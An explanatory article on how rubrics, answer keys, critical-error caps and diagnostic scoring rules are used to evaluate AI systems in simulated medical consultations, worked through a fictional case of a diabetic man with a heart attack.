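# Scoring AI medical consultations with rubrics: diagnosis, uncertainty and caps for critical errors

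## What a consultation rubric measures and where it comes from

A consultation rubric is a written set of criteria, with points or levels attached, for grading the whole conversation between a patient and whoever is acting as the doctor, from the first complaint to the follow-up advice. Medical schools have graded students in roughly this way for half a century. Researchers now do the same with AI systems that take a patient's history, suggest a diagnosis and advise on what to do next.

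For years, medical AI systems were usually tested with exam questions. In the established benchmarks, as Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues observe in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (2026), every system receives the same input, responds once, and is marked on whether its response matches a reference answer. An exam question about chest pain gives the patient's age, the character of the pain, the sweating and the heart tracing, mostly in medical language, and then offers four or five diagnoses to choose from. A real patient having a heart attack may mention only indigestion at first and give the other details only when asked. The question writer has already gathered those details and removed the irrelevant ones. Exam questions also usually place the patient with a doctor, while a real patient may be at home deciding whether to call an ambulance.

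Multiple-choice marking also doesn't measure how a system weighs the alternatives. A correct answer earns full credit whether the system considered a torn aorta and rejected it or never thought of one. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, hold that exam-style accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model reasons over a patient's record. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, note that models with impressive exam scores have had limited impact in practice and that few are in routine clinical use. They attribute this partly to how evaluators test models, though hospitals have other reasons to adopt software slowly. Exams are still useful because a system that does not know the signs of a heart attack will not ask about them, and an exam is an easy way to detect that gap.

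### The working vocabulary

A rubric for a chest-pain consultation might have twenty items worth a hundred points in total. Each item is a criterion, such as "asks whether the pain spreads to the arm", that a grader can usually mark yes or no. For qualities that come in degrees, the rubric has a scale, and each level has an anchor, which describes what the consultation must show to earn that level. Jiang and colleagues use such anchors for emergencies. A response that recognises something serious but recommends no suitable route to care gets 2 out of 5, while one that gives a clear and timely recommendation of the right route gets 4.

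Graders also need a case key, which describes a good answer for a particular patient. Clinicians finalize it before anyone reads a response. For a patient with chest pain, the key might list heart attack as an acceptable diagnosis, the question about the arm as essential, and calling an ambulance as the required action. It also lists critical errors, which are actions or omissions that could cause serious harm, such as telling this patient to take an antacid and wait.

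The differential diagnosis is the ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's complaint. For chest pain, the list might start with heart attack, then inflammation of the sac around the heart, then acid reflux. The ranking depends mostly on likelihood, but a dangerous condition can belong on the list even when it is improbable. Clinicians call such a condition a must-not-miss diagnosis, and a torn aorta is a standard example.

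A model grader is a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human rater. It reads the transcript, takes the criterion about the arm, and returns "met" or "not met". Its main attraction is lower cost. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) describes grading by physicians as slow and expensive, and notes that studies tend to rely on small panels, often from one institution, so a different panel might not reproduce the result. Results can also change with the choice of model grader. Buckley and colleagues had three leading models mark the same answers to a set of diagnostic cases against the same rubric. The physicians' mean score was 74%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave 74%, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%.

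### Instruments built for human clinicians

Most of these parts are older than the AI systems they are now used to grade. Fifty years ago, a clinical examination in Britain was a long case followed by a series of short ones. According to a recent history, *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, it tested physical examination but largely left out history taking, and in 1974 the physician John Stokes published a critique recommending a checklist to make the marking more reliable. The objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, emerged in Scotland soon afterwards. Students rotate through short timed stations, each with a set task, such as taking a history from a person trained to play the patient. At the observed stations, an examiner fills in a checklist that the panel agreed in advance. Every student therefore faces much the same problem and is marked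 against the same list, so the result depends less on chance.

The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, an American professional body, designed the Assessment of Reasoning Tool (ART) for supervisors who listen to a trainee present a case aloud. The supervisor rates whether the trainee gathered information with hypotheses in mind, summed up the problem well, ranked the differential, aimed tests and treatment at the diagnoses that mattered most, and reflected on their own thinking. The tool describes the behaviour expected at each level. Cohen, Sur and colleagues explain in *Teaching Diagnostic Reasoning to Faculty Using an Assessment for Learning Tool* (2020) that the supervisor need not have watched the trainee with the patient, because the tool assesses the presentation. This is convenient on a busy ward but leaves a gap when grading a consultation, since a fluent presentation can hide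 the trainee's failure to ask the patient a question.

One medical school has tried to close this gap by adapting ART for an OSCE that 136 senior students sat. *Assessment of Clinical Reasoning During a High Stakes Medical Student OSCE* reports mixed results. Reasoning scores rose with scores for history taking and communication, but the reasoning items had only borderline internal consistency, though the part on summarizing the problem did better.

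R-IDEA grades the written assessment section of a hospital admission note. A rater gives up to four points for the summary of the problem and up to two each for the differential, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the explanation of an alternative, for a total between 0 and 10. The scoring anchors make rating close to counting. For example, full marks for explaining the leading diagnosis require at least two objective findings that support it. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, by Schaye, Miller and colleagues, tested the scale in 2021 on 252 notes by 30 trainees. When three physicians rated the same notes, their agreement was 0.84 on a measure with a maximum of 1. Agreement on an older version without the anchors was 0.55, but that estimate came from only 15 notes and its margin of error was too wide to prove much.

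R-IDEA's raters did not have the full chart, so they judged whether the note displayed reasoning, not whether it was correct. A well-argued case for the wrong disease can therefore score 10. Schaye and colleagues set 6 as the threshold for high quality, and a note can reach it without explaining anything, with four points for a complete summary and two for a clearly ranked differential. Evaluators have used R-IDEA despite these limitations. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* describes automated graders, including language models, for two parts of the scale, built with more than a thousand notes by trainees in New York and Cincinnati. One of the studies that Buckley and colleagues re-graded by machine compared chatbots with attending physicians on R-IDEA.

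The script concordance test takes on cases with no single right answer. The candidate reads a short scenario, considers a possible diagnosis or action, receives one new finding, and marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how far the finding strengthens or weakens that option. A panel of experienced clinicians takes the same test individually, and their answers become the key. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give the usual formula:

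credit for an answer = panel members who chose it ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

In an example from Fournier and colleagues, fifteen panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. An answer of −2 then scores the full point, −1 scores 2/15 (0.13), 0 scores 1/15, and the positive answers score nothing. The method gives partial credit for a minority view held by some experienced doctors, which a conventional answer key cannot do. They advise a panel of ten to twenty, with at least fifteen when the stakes are high.

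*Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* reviews two weaknesses that critics have found in these tests. Candidates can raise their scores by avoiding the extreme answers, whatever they think of the case. Also, when researchers compared the judgments of a panel of emergency consultants with published figures for how much each finding should shift a diagnosis, they came to doubt that the panel was a sound reference. Agreement with experts is still good evidence of sound judgment, although experts can make the same mistake as each other.

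The rubric that Jiang and colleagues propose for AI has seven domains and draws on the OSCE, ART and the script concordance test, along with newer AI benchmarks. Evidence supporting the older instruments does not validate the new rubric. Jiang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether raters agree when they use it, or whether its scores track anything of clinical value. They also caution that a language model's written explanation may not reflect the process that produced its answer, so they claim to grade only "expressed clinical reasoning", the reasoning visible in the response.

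### From multiple choice to graded dialogue

CRAFT-MD, which researchers at Harvard and Stanford published in January 2025, was an early alternative to exam-style testing. One AI agent played the patient, the model under test asked questions and gave a diagnosis, and another agent graded that diagnosis. Human experts then reviewed the encounters, including how well the model had gathered the patient's history. The team tested four models on 2,000 case descriptions across 12 medical specialties. According to Harvard Medical School, all four did well on exam-style questions, but their accuracy fell when they had to answer without a list of options. They also did worse in back-and-forth conversation than when given a summary of the conversation, and they often failed to ask for the information they needed.

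Those four models are long out of date, so their results don't describe current systems. The design has lasted better, partly because it takes little expert time. The team estimated that 10,000 conversations would take two to three days of computing plus about 16 hours of expert time. If people played the patients and did the grading, they estimated it would take 500 hours for the role-playing and another 650 for the grading.

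AgentClinic, a simulated clinic, explicitly adopted the OSCE format. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* describes a version in which four agents act as the doctor, the patient, the source of measurements and a moderator. They interact for up to 20 turns, and then the doctor must commit to a diagnosis. The scenarios include 214 adapted from board-exam questions. By the end of 2025, there were enough practice-based tests, including HealthBench, for *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, to contrast them as a group with exam-style tests.

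Grading a consultation only on its final diagnosis leaves out a lot, because a system can name the right diagnosis without gathering the information to support it. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 the opening words of 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all published too late to be in its training data. The cases typically ran to a thousand words. After about 40 of them, the model's list of ten diagnoses included the correct one in 42% of cases and ranked it first in 12%. Some of this is skill, since experienced doctors also form hypotheses within seconds. But a grader who credits any mention in a list of ten rewards guesses, and cannot tell from the list whether the system would have asked for the rest of the case.

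Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, writing in *PLOS Medicine* in July 2026, argue that medical agents should be graded on how they reach an answer as well as on the answer itself. These agents are systems that gather information, use tools and adapt as they go. Checking only the final answer cannot catch some of their failures, such as settling on a diagnosis too early or reaching the right one in a way no clinician would. For a patient with abdominal pain, for example, the history guides the blood tests, and their results guide the scan. They consider a correct diagnosis after needless or badly ordered tests to be worse care than the same diagnosis after an efficient workup.

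They would therefore grade whether each action made sense at the time, whether the system avoided unsafe steps, and whether it avoided unnecessary tests and costs. Unsafe steps include failing to ask about warning signs and recommending a treatment without checking for reasons against it. They want the reference to define a range of acceptable practice rather than one fixed answer, because good doctors differ. The article is an argument without new data, and they acknowledge that such benchmarks will be expensive to build. It also focuses mainly on hospital workflows. In a conversation with a patient at home, there may be no scan to order, and the most likely waste is an unnecessary trip to the emergency department.

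### The three questions

A consultation score has to reflect whether the diagnosis was right, whether the system handled uncertainty well, and whether anything dangerous happened. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, one system may correctly suspect a heart attack but suggest an appointment next week. Another may wrongly blame the gallbladder but admit that it cannot rule out a heart problem and send for an ambulance. The second system's patient is more likely to survive, even though the first system made the better diagnosis. A third system may correctly diagnose a heart attack with complete confidence after two questions, but another patient who gives the same two answers could have a torn aorta, for which some heart attack treatments are dangerous.

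Instruments for assessing human clinicians cover diagnosis, uncertainty and critical errors unevenly. R-IDEA, as its designers tested it, doesn't score whether the diagnosis is correct, and the script concordance test deals almost entirely with reasoning under uncertainty. An OSCE checklist can include safety items, but if the examiner only adds up the points, a student can miss a critical item and still pass comfortably. Scoring an AI system the same way could give it 95 points out of 100 for a courteous, thorough consultation in which it never told a patient who needed an ambulance to call one. Some evaluators therefore cap the total score when a critical error occurs.

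## Writing the case and its key before grading begins

In a fictional test case, a 58-year-old man with diabetes is having a heart attack. He has had discomfort in his upper abdomen for two hours and is sweating. The discomfort began after dinner, and he blames the meal. The case is a good test because his complaint suggests a stomach problem, and because diabetes can dull the chest pain that usually signals a heart attack.

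The choice of patient limits what a test can find. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that talks to patients, on 100 scenarios from an organisation that prepares OSCEs. In one scenario, Maria Lopez, aged 38, also has upper-abdominal discomfort, a dull ache that has lasted a week and is worse after meals. She has been taking ibuprofen almost daily for her knee, and she has gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining. The right plan is to stop the ibuprofen, start an acid-reducing drug and reassess her in two to four weeks. Similar advice could kill the 58-year-old, so one list of good actions for upper-abdominal discomfort cannot serve both patients.

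A set of cases also needs some patients who are no longer ill. If every case were an emergency, a system that sent everybody to hospital would get full marks for its advice. Nagda and colleagues therefore included, in each of five clinical areas, two cases in which the complaint had already resolved. They left out skin disease because actors could show little of it, so their scores don't measure how well a system assesses rashes.

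### Filling in the key

The case author first fixes the decision point, the moment at which graders will judge the system. For the man with diabetes, this is when the system gives its advice. He is still at home and has not had a heart tracing or blood tests. Hospital tests will confirm the heart attack later that night, but the key cannot rely on those results because the system cannot have them yet.

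Jiang and colleagues distinguish between the information in the case, the information the system obtained and the information it used. A system that never asks about other symptoms fails to obtain the fact that the patient is sweating, which is a different mistake from being told about the sweating and ignoring it. A grader can tell these mistakes apart only if the case file records what there was to find.

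Next, the author lists the diagnoses that a competent doctor could defend at the decision point, including different names for the same condition. Then the author divides the questions into essential and useful. Jiang and colleagues call a question essential if leaving it out would materially compromise the assessment or the decision, and they want the author to justify each one from what the patient has presented so far. A long list of essential questions would penalise a system for acting quickly in an emergency. Three answers are enough to send this man to hospital, and each further question delays his treatment.

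Jiang and colleagues would give credit for the required action if the response recommends any route to care that meets the clinical need, but not if it merely lists several routes. Telling the man that he could try a pharmacist, see his doctor or call an ambulance would get no credit, even though one of the three is right.

The finished key looks like this:

| Part of the key | Entry for the 58-year-old man |
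|---|---|
| Decision point | The system gives its advice; he is at home, with no test results |
| Acceptable leading diagnosis | Heart attack, or acute coronary syndrome (the wider term for a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) |
| Acceptable alternatives | Acid reflux, gastritis, gallbladder disease, inflamed pancreas, torn aorta |
| Must-not-miss diagnosis | Heart attack |
| Essential questions | Are there other symptoms, such as sweating or breathlessness? Is there any discomfort in the chest, arm, jaw or back? Does he have any medical conditions? |
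| Useful questions | Does food or position change it? Has it happened before? What medicines does he take? Does he smoke? Is there heart disease in the family? |
| Required action | Emergency care now, by ambulance, or with someone else driving if no ambulance can come soon |
| Critical errors | Advising anything slower than immediate emergency care; telling him that his heart is not the cause |

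The case file contains the patient's answers. He reports the discomfort and the dinner without prompting. He mentions the sweating and the diabetes only if a question prompts him to. He has no discomfort in his chest, arm, jaw or back.

### Why the key comes first

Suppose two systems now see this patient. In consultation A, the system asks all eight questions, warmly acknowledges his worry, and explains how a heavy meal can irritate the stomach. It lists indigestion first and heart attack second, and advises an antacid and a visit to his doctor next week. In consultation B, the system asks only the three essential questions, tells him plainly that this could be a heart attack, offers no other diagnosis, and sends him to emergency care at once.

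Hindsight can mislead an author who writes the key after reading these transcripts. Knowing that the hospital found a heart attack, the author may treat the diagnosis as obvious and refuse credit to any list that puts something else first. Jiang and colleagues warn against this, since a ranking can be defensible on the evidence available at the time and still turn out wrong. Hindsight can also make bad advice look sensible. If the man had turned out to have indigestion, Consultation A's plan would have seemed reasonable, although it would have been just as reckless when given.

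The other danger is favouritism, which may be unintentional. Consultation A explained the effect of a heavy meal, and an author who admired the explanation might add "explains dietary triggers" to the key. The author might also soften "emergency care now" to "prompt medical review", which a visit next week could arguably satisfy. Each change is easy to defend alone, but together they could reverse the result. Hiding the systems' names from graders does not prevent this, because the author can favour a style without knowing which system produced it.

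Jiang and colleagues argue for fixing the key in advance as a design principle, but do not measure how much bias this removes. Still, the step takes very little work, and a dated copy of the key lets an outsider check that nobody changed it later. Jiang and colleagues also argue that evaluators should not choose weights after seeing which system benefits.

Sometimes a response exposes a mistake in the key, such as leaving out a safe route to care. Jiang and colleagues recommend that evaluators document the change, keep the original ratings, and regrade every affected response under the new rule. Regrading only the response that exposed the mistake would give the system that produced it an advantage. They also want any later study of agreement between raters to use new material, because the old responses have shaped the rubric.

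### Scales, yes-or-no items and case-specific lists

The key defines what counts as good care, but graders need it in a form they can mark, such as a scale with anchors. For information seeking, Jiang and colleagues give 2 out of 5 to a system that asks some relevant questions but misses an essential one, and 4 to a system that covers the essentials with targeted, well-timed questions. With a scale, graders can account for a system that asked everything but in a muddled order, which a simple count of questions would miss. But two raters who agree on everything that happened can still give different scores, one a 3 and the other a 4.

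In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had physicians grade second opinions by language models on a scale from 0 to 3. A 1 means a major deficiency, and a 2 means a mostly adequate response with a noticeable limitation. The four-level scale has no middle score for undecided raters to choose. Raters had to give 0 for factual accuracy to any final report containing a fabricated and clinically significant fact, such as a test result absent from the case, however well the report was written.

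Evaluators should also set a rule for other close calls when they write the key. For the man with diabetes, a rater torn between two levels gives the lower one and notes the reason. Giving the higher one would also work if every rater did the same. Jiang and colleagues raise a related problem with scales that describe only levels 1, 3 and 5. Evaluators should either write the missing descriptions before grading or use only the three described levels, so that raters do not invent their own meaning for a 4.

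Yes-or-no items avoid much of this. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how a Google team broke graded scales and open-ended questions into many narrow yes-or-no items, which they call a Precise Boolean rubric. The team tested it on answers to questions about metabolic health, including diabetes and obesity. Raters agreed with each other significantly more often than they did on the graded scales.

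The full list had too many items for human raters to complete in practice. The team therefore made an adaptive version, which keeps only the items relevant to the question and answer being graded. It preserved the high agreement, cut grading time by more than half, and was quicker to use than the graded scales. Three medical experts first judged which items were relevant, and a language model later did the filtering. The model's choices were right 77% of the time, which was accurate enough to keep the gain in agreement.

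This study has two limits when applied to consultations. Its graders scored answers to health queries, so they never had to follow a history as it unfolded. Its filter uses the response to decide which rubric items apply. If Consultation A had never mentioned the heart, a filter like this might have dropped the items about the heart and so hidden the omission. Filtering by the case alone, before any response exists, would avoid this. High agreement also doesn't show that a list is complete, since raters can agree perfectly on one that lacks the most important item.

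A case-specific list is written for one patient. Nagda and colleagues gave each scenario its own 20-point rubric. In the gastritis case, history taking earns up to six points, observation and examination up to four, reasoning and treatment up to four each, and communication up to two. One item is a review of the patient's medicines, especially anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. The evaluators, all primary care physicians, marked each item as fully, partly or not met, for full, half or zero credit. They also rated qualities such as empathy on five-point scales, so one study can combine the different forms.

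Half credit suits items with several parts. One item in the gastritis rubric covers nausea, vomiting and bleeding, so a doctor who asks only about nausea has completed part of it. Half credit works poorly for a required action, because telling a patient who needs an ambulance to "see someone soon" does not partly meet the requirement. The key for the man with diabetes therefore scores the questions, the required action and the critical errors as yes or no, and uses a five-level scale for qualities such as the handling of uncertainty.

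Case-specific items can still be ambiguous. The gastritis key lists a peptic ulcer as a plausible alternative diagnosis, but the rubric gives two points for appropriately ruling out urgent conditions, such as an ulcer. A doctor who explains that a video call cannot exclude an ulcer might get full credit from one evaluator and half from another. Having two clinicians apply the key to a made-up transcript would probably expose such conflicts before they affected any real scores.

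### Criteria written by clinicians and by models

Writing such lists takes a lot of expert time. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, has more than 48,000 criteria, and 262 physicians helped to validate them. To save time, researchers have tried having language models write the criteria.

Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) kept clinicians as reviewers in *MedDialogRubrics*. A model drafts "must-ask" questions for each case from medical guidelines. A second model scores the draft for relevance, coverage and clarity, and a further check tests whether it includes the warning signs that the guidelines require. Drafts that fail go back for revision. Three experts then vote on each remaining question, which stays if at least two want to keep it. One sample question, about chest tightness, sweating, breathlessness and pain spreading to the left arm or jaw, would suit the man with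 diabetes well.

The experts can suggest better wording, but voting to keep or delete questions does not add any that the model failed to propose. The lists are also long. The benchmark has over 60,000 criteria for 5,200 invented patients, or roughly a dozen each, including questions about work, travel and the effect of symptoms on daily life. That is reasonable for measuring how complete a history is. But the man with diabetes was having a heart attack, and a list that long would favour Consultation A and mark Consultation B down for not asking about his job.

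Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, used an AI system instead of clinicians to write the rubrics. The system searches trusted medical sources, breaks the results into single facts, works out what the user needs, and combines the two into a weighted rubric. It then checks the rubric for gaps and unsupported items. For 254 HealthBench conversations, a language model judged how many of the physicians' criteria the generated rubrics covered. They covered 50.2%, compared with 40.8% for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote in one step without the search.

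Only about 29% of the generated requirements matched anything the physicians had written. The rest may still be right, since physicians also leave things out, but someone would have to check them. The coverage figure also counts every requirement equally, so missing a physician's point about courtesy lowers it as much as missing one about an emergency.

Coverage fell by 14.6 percentage points when Chen and colleagues removed the step that works out the user's needs and circumstances, but by only 0.4 points when they removed the step that breaks the evidence into facts. General medical knowledge is apparently easier to automate than recognising what matters for a particular person. They built the system on Llama 3.3, an older open model, and a current one might do better. They also tested it on fixed pairs of questions and responses, not live consultations. For now, the sensible approach is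 to have a model draft the list and a clinician revise it, adding items as well as deleting them. The clinician should also write the required actions and critical errors personally.

### Who plays the patient

A person or a computer program then has to play the 58-year-old man. Nagda and colleagues used 15 professional actors. The script for the gastritis case lists what the patient volunteers, what she reveals only if asked, and how she behaves, including a slightly tired voice and a hand on the upper abdomen. Actors perform naturally and can press where it hurts when asked. But they are expensive and can't easily sweat on cue, so an actor playing the man would have to describe his sweating in words.

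A physician can play the patient instead, and will better handle questions the script doesn't cover. But physicians know which details matter, and one who answers a vague question with "no radiation to the arm" has given the system information it should have had to ask for.

A language model is the cheapest way to simulate a patient. Nagda and colleagues used one while developing AMIE, with captions in place of physical signs, and used actors for the main study. However, a model playing a patient makes things up. Gong and colleagues reduced this by splitting each patient's record into single facts and instructing the model to keep to them. A second mechanism blocks replies that contradict the record and gives the model the correct fact. The measured rate of invention fell from 0.129 with ordinary instructions to 0.049 with both measures.

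Their simulated patient still improvises when the record has no answer, giving a plausible reply that contradicts nothing in the record. This is harmless for a question about hobbies, but if the man's file did not mention sweating, the simulated patient might deny it and steer a good system away from a heart diagnosis. The file therefore needs an answer to every essential question, including those where the answer is no.

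Questioning can fail even when the file is complete, so Jiang and colleagues would record three things for each essential question: whether the system asked it, whether it got the information, and, if not, who was responsible. Suppose the system in Consultation B asks about other symptoms and the simulated patient reports none, although the file lists sweating. The system gets credit for the question, and the grader logs a simulator error. The system also loses no credit when the patient does not know the answer. But it gets no credit for asking about sweating if it only noted in its own records that it meant to ask.

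Even with the log, the evaluator can't grade the rest of that consultation against the key. Once the patient has denied sweating, the system is advising a man whose symptoms differ from those in the key, so the evaluator should repeat the run before grading the advice.

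## Scoring the diagnosis and the differential

Consultation A listed indigestion first and heart attack second, while consultation B listed only heart attack. Scoring rules differ on whether A gets credit for its second entry and whether B loses credit for offering no alternatives.

### Matching the answer to the key

Under exact match, the system names one diagnosis and gets the point if it is in the answer key. This rule rewards committing to a diagnosis and gives nothing for a near miss. Consultation B gets the point and Consultation A doesn't.

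Top-k accuracy applies the same idea to a list. It is the percentage of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries, where k is usually 1, 3, 5 or 10. Consultation A fails at top-1 but succeeds at top-3, where it scores the same as Consultation B. Top-1 measures the accuracy of the system's first choice, while top-10 mostly measures whether the system listed the correct diagnosis at all.

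Studies also differ in what they accept as a match. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared an early version of AMIE with 20 primary care physicians. Its specialist raters accepted any diagnosis that was identical, very close or closely related to the correct one. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether each predicted diagnosis was correct, yes or no. A closely related condition might pass the first test and fail the second, so readers need to know each study's matching rule before comparing top-5 figures.

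### Grading how close the answer came

The Bond score measures how close a list of possible diagnoses comes to the correct one. A list gets 5 if it contains the correct diagnosis, 4 for something very close, 3 for something closely related that might have helped, 2 for something related but unlikely to help, and 0 if nothing comes close; no list gets a 1. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used it in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* to grade o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on difficult diagnostic cases. The scale gives some credit for a wrong but useful diagnosis, such as angina when the patient is having a heart attack. But the score doesn't depend on where the correct diagnosis appears in the list, so both consultations score 5.

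*MEDEVOEVAL* (Zhang, 2026) tested AI doctors in a simulated outpatient clinic where each had to submit a single diagnosis. An exact or equivalent diagnosis scores 1.00, a mostly correct one 0.75, and a partly correct one with a moderate omission 0.50. A limited error that is not dangerous scores 0.25, and a dangerous or clearly wrong diagnosis scores 0. Unlike the Bond score, this scale separates harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Consultation A's first choice, indigestion, would score 0 for this patient, and Consultation B would score 1.00.

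Zhang's procedure then lowers the diagnosis grade if the management plan has a major fault. Suppose Consultation A had submitted "heart attack" but still advised an antacid and a visit next week. The diagnosis would match the key, but the plan would lower its grade. One argument for this is that a correct diagnosis doesn't help the patient if the advice ignores it. But the plan already has its own score, so the same fault counts twice, and readers can't tell from a low diagnosis grade whether the system got the disease or the treatment wrong.

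The rule had only a modest effect. It changed whether a diagnosis counted as strictly correct in 127 of 2,520 outputs, about 5%, and the four models Zhang compared ranked in the same order without it. Publishing the diagnosis match both with and without the adjustment, as Zhang did, lets readers choose which to use.

Finer grading scales also make agreement harder. Two physicians graded the same 80 outputs for Zhang on a five-grade scale and gave the same grade 71% of the time. They agreed 91% of the time on whether the diagnosis was at least mostly correct.

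*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 996 online consultations, grades diagnoses in three tiers. An "accurate" response matches the main diagnosis, covers the alternatives in the answer key well, creates no clear safety risk, and avoids redundant entries. An "acceptable" response covers the main diagnosis but is vaguer than the key, misses some alternatives, or lists too many diagnoses of the same kind. An "unacceptable" response misses or contradicts the main diagnosis, or gives diagnoses that create a safety risk or impede the care the patient needs.

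The tiers allow for cases without a firm answer. If the key lists only "fever of unknown origin", a system that suggests plausible causes passes even if it never uses that phrase. For the man with diabetes, Consultation B would be acceptable because it covers the heart attack but none of the alternatives. Consultation A also mentions the heart attack, but it puts indigestion first, which impedes emergency care, so a grader would probably call it unacceptable.

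### Partial credit for related conditions

Lim and colleagues tried to make partial credit less dependent on a grader's opinion. They used ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, which arranges conditions in a tree. Influenza, for instance, belongs to the chapter on respiratory diseases and, within that, to the section on influenza and pneumonia. Below the section come the category and the subcategory. Their H-DDx method first converts each diagnosis to a code and adds every broader code above it. It does this for both the system's list and the key, and then compares the two sets. For a single case, the calculation reduces to:

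score = 2 × codes in both sets ÷ (codes in the key + codes in the answer)

Unrelated diagnoses lower the score because they add codes to the answer without adding matches. Over many cases, the method separately averages the share of the answer's codes that match the key and the share of the key's codes that the answer covers. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

One of their examples is a 48-year-old woman with bronchiectasis, a condition in which the airways are damaged and widened. The key also listed bronchitis, a lung tumour, tuberculosis and fluid on the lungs, which made 13 codes with the broader ones added. GPT-4o included bronchiectasis among its five diagnoses, but only 3 of its 16 codes were in the key, so it scored 6/29, or 0.21. MediPhi, a small medical model, left bronchiectasis out but scored 16/28, or 0.57, because 8 of its 15 codes were in the key.

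Pneumonia, which is in the same chapter as bronchiectasis, added nothing to MediPhi's score because the model had also listed bronchitis, which already earned the credit for that chapter. Lim and colleagues attribute the result to near misses such as pneumonia, but MediPhi scored higher because it named three other conditions on the expected list. The method therefore measures overlap with the whole key, and a list can score well without the patient's actual diagnosis. Among the 22 models tested on 730 synthetic cases, MediPhi ranked 20th by top-5 accuracy and 2nd by H-DDx.

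A classification of diseases is also an imperfect guide to clinical similarity. A torn aorta and a heart attack are in the same chapter, so confusing them earns partial credit, even though that mistake can be dangerous. Indigestion is in a different chapter, but confusing it with a heart attack is the mistake most likely to harm the man with diabetes.

The choice of rule affects the scores of his two consultations. At the category level, the six diagnoses in his key expand to 12 codes. Consultation A's two diagnoses expand to six codes, five of which match the key, so it scores 10/18. Consultation B's single diagnosis expands to three codes, all of which match, so it scores 6/15.

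| Scoring rule | Consultation A | Consultation B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match or top-1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bond score | 5 | 5 |
| Five grades of Zhang | 0 | 1.00 |
| Three tiers of Zhu and colleagues | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| H-DDx | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Consultation B wins under three of these rules, ties under two and loses under H-DDx. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the answers could produce any of these results.

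### Why the differential needs its own score

The leading diagnosis is the system's best guess, and the next doctor uses the differential to decide which tests to order and which dangers to exclude in case that guess is wrong. Consultation B's guess was right, but it gave no alternatives to consider if the heart tracing and blood tests came back normal. This does little harm when the patient is on his way to an emergency department, where doctors will draw up their own list. It would matter more if the system were advising a nurse in a remote clinic. Consultation A had the opposite fault, a fairly sensible list in a dangerous order, and a single diagnosis score can't distinguish the two faults.

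Specialists in the AMIE study rated each list's appropriateness against the key on five levels, from very inappropriate to very appropriate, and its completeness on four, from "major candidates missing" to a list with every reasonable candidate. In separate questions, they rated how close the list came to the probable diagnosis, on a scale like the Bond score, and how close it came to any of the plausible alternatives. Separate ratings let a reader see when a list contained the right diagnosis but little else of use.

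The same study also used a broader item from a British clinical examination, which shows why the quality of a differential and whether it includes the correct diagnosis are better scored separately. The item's lowest level describes a poor differential that fails to consider the correct diagnosis, and its highest describes a sensible one that includes it. A poor differential that includes the correct diagnosis fits neither description, so each rater has to decide how to score it.

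*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can do well at one of the two abilities and poorly at the other. The researchers tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case was presented in steps, with questions in five domains: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management, and miscellaneous clinical reasoning. The researchers ran every case three times, producing 16,254 responses. Medical students marked these against the manual's answers, giving full credit only when a response included every correct option and no incorrect ones.

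Rao and colleagues combined the domains into a score called PrIME-LLM. They drew each model's accuracy on a chart with five axes, joined the points into a polygon, and divided its area by the area for a perfect model. Since the polygon consists of five triangles with the same angle at the centre, the score works out as:

PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

Here a to e are the accuracies in the five domains, in their order around the chart. Multiplying neighbours penalises a model for being weak in one domain, which is the purpose of the score. As a side effect, a model with 85% in every domain gets only 0.72. Another side effect is that the score depends on the order of the axes. A model with perfect scores in three domains and 50% in the other two gets 0.65 if the weak domains are neighbours and 0.60 if they are not.

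The models' PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, with Grok 4 scoring highest. The paper's abstract lists Gemini 1.5 Flash last, but its results section lists Claude 3.5 Haiku last. Models optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others. Plain accuracy ranged more narrowly, from 0.81 to 0.90, and Rao and colleagues conclude that it hides important differences. But squaring the accuracy figures gives 0.66 and 0.81, so the arithmetic alone would widen the range. The two measures also ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

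The results for the separate domains are more informative. Rao and colleagues define the failure rate as the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. This rate often exceeded 80% for the differential, and 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical research, reports that it was above 80% for all 21 models. Models failed least often on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study, says every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information.

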